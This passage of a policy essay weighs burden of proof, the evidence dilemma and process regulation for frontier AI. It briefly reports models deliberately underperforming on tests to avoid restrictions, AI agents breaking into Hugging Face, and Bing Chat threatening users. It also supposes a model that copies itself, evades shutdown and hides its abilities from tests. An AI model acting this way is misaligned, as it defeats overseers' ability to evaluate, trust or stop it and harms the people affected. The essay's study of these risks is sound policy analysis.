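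Zvi collects several replies in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to enforce. He is right, and the difference matters because a single hidden project could defeat a ban on superintelligence. Zvi, who signed the Statement, doesn't think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. He also argues that people who expect superintelligence to be far off should not mind the ban, because it would hardly affect them for years.

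Zvi's last point suggests a partial compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly defend the freedom to build and release AI systems of roughly the present kind, while the Statement concerns only systems that would outperform all humans at most mental tasks. Governments could bear the burden for present-day systems, and developers could bear it for the more capable ones. The two sides would still disagree about where the boundary between them lies, and a company might discover only afterwards that it had crossed it.

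### The cost of waiting

More evidence would help either side meet its burden of proof, but collecting it takes time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules that may be hard to remove. If they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm they hoped to prevent may happen first.

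Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they conclude that dealing with a possible loss of control could require a lot of preparation in advance, even though the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk are all unusually unclear. This dilemma is fairly uncontroversial. Kapoor helped to write their report, and Hinton and Narayanan were among its senior advisers, though they may not agree with all of it.

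They also explain why the evidence arrives late. Developers keep much of what they know to themselves, and test results do not reliably predict what a system will do in use. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and some have deliberately done badly in experiments when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. When the report came out in February 2026, researchers had seen attempts to evade oversight mostly in laboratory experiments, but five months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

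*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that waits for evidence may never get it. In early 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, though other researchers could have learned from one. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because the documents might lose them a lawsuit.

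Casper and colleagues add that industries have often asked for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. They invite readers to guess which of three quotations concern AI. All three urge caution until the science is clearer, and they are hard to tell apart. One is from a cancer doctor's testimony about tobacco in 1965, another from an article about global warming in 1990, and the third from a letter by members of Congress about AI in 2024.

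Their solution distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a rule about nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation but is a reason to adopt process regulation immediately, because process rules produce evidence. If a government makes developers register their largest models and chooses the threshold badly, a few companies will have done some unnecessary paperwork.

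They list 15 measures of this kind, including independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US in February 2025 and found that only the EU had fully enacted a rule on reporting incidents.

Advocates of evidence-based policy have a good reply to the comparison with tobacco. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was resisting existing evidence, and a government that followed that evidence would have acted. But most of the evidence about a loss of control over AI is still missing. Casper and colleagues also chose their examples from dangers that proved real, and someone could find similar calls for patience about dangers that didn't.

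The advocates' strongest reply is that they demand strong evidence only for measures that commit a government heavily. Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues said so in the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise most, and they also called for testing and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues, for their part, accept that thin evidence can justify postponing a ban. The two groups therefore disagree less about what to do now than the title of the critique suggests. (Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the article's authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. That is a reason to read it carefully, but the argument does not depend on who makes it.)

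Neither group has fully dealt with a danger that would become obvious only when it was too late. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI systems will begin to improve themselves within two to ten years and will eventually be far more capable than anything people have studied. If that is right, reports about today's systems might be of little use in judging those later ones, and a government that waited for a clear warning could have very little time to respond.

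Agreeing on a response before the evidence arrives can save time. Bengio and colleagues discuss such "if-then" commitments among other approaches. For example, a developer might promise to stop training a model if tests show that it can copy itself to outside computers and evade attempts to shut it down. A sceptic and a worried colleague can both accept this promise, because the sceptic expects that it will never take effect and the colleague expects that it will be needed. Many of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debates said that a real demonstration of this sort would change their views. But the commitment works only if the tests detect these abilities, so a model that hid them would not trigger it.

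### Measures that help either way

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the existential risk is negligible. Under the decision rule, the other benefits of such a policy must be enough to justify it when the probability is close to zero. Better computer security in hospitals easily meets this test because criminals already attack hospitals' computers. Researchers with very different fears about AI can support it without first agreeing on a probability.

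However, the test is too strict to require of every policy. A seat belt would fail it, since it is useless to someone who never crashes. The testing programme in the earlier example might fail too, although it was worth having at any risk above 0.125%. One reader of their 2024 essay reasonably asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful on balance if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide measures for making society more resilient into four groups and describe three of them as "no regret" policies. The fourth includes encouraging competition through open models, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. But Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open model after its release, so changing course wouldn't undo earlier releases.

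The measures in the other three groups overlap a good deal with Casper and colleagues' list. Both include transparency from developers, incident reports, and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers around the world agree on, likewise asks policymakers to set up ways for leading developers to report evidence.

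Some governments and companies have acted without agreeing how likely a catastrophe is. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most of these efforts are voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn them into law. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, saying that regulation must follow "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed a law, in effect since January 2026, that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. His decisions fit Casper and colleagues' distinction between substantive rules, like the one he vetoed, and process rules, like the one he signed.

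The US federal government has done less. It restricts exports of advanced chips, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a modest intervention. But as of May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety research. People on both sides of the argument about AI support all three, so disagreement about the probability of catastrophe can't be the main obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the government's difficulty with ordinary lawmaking, which requires it to pass legislation, find money and coordinate many agencies.
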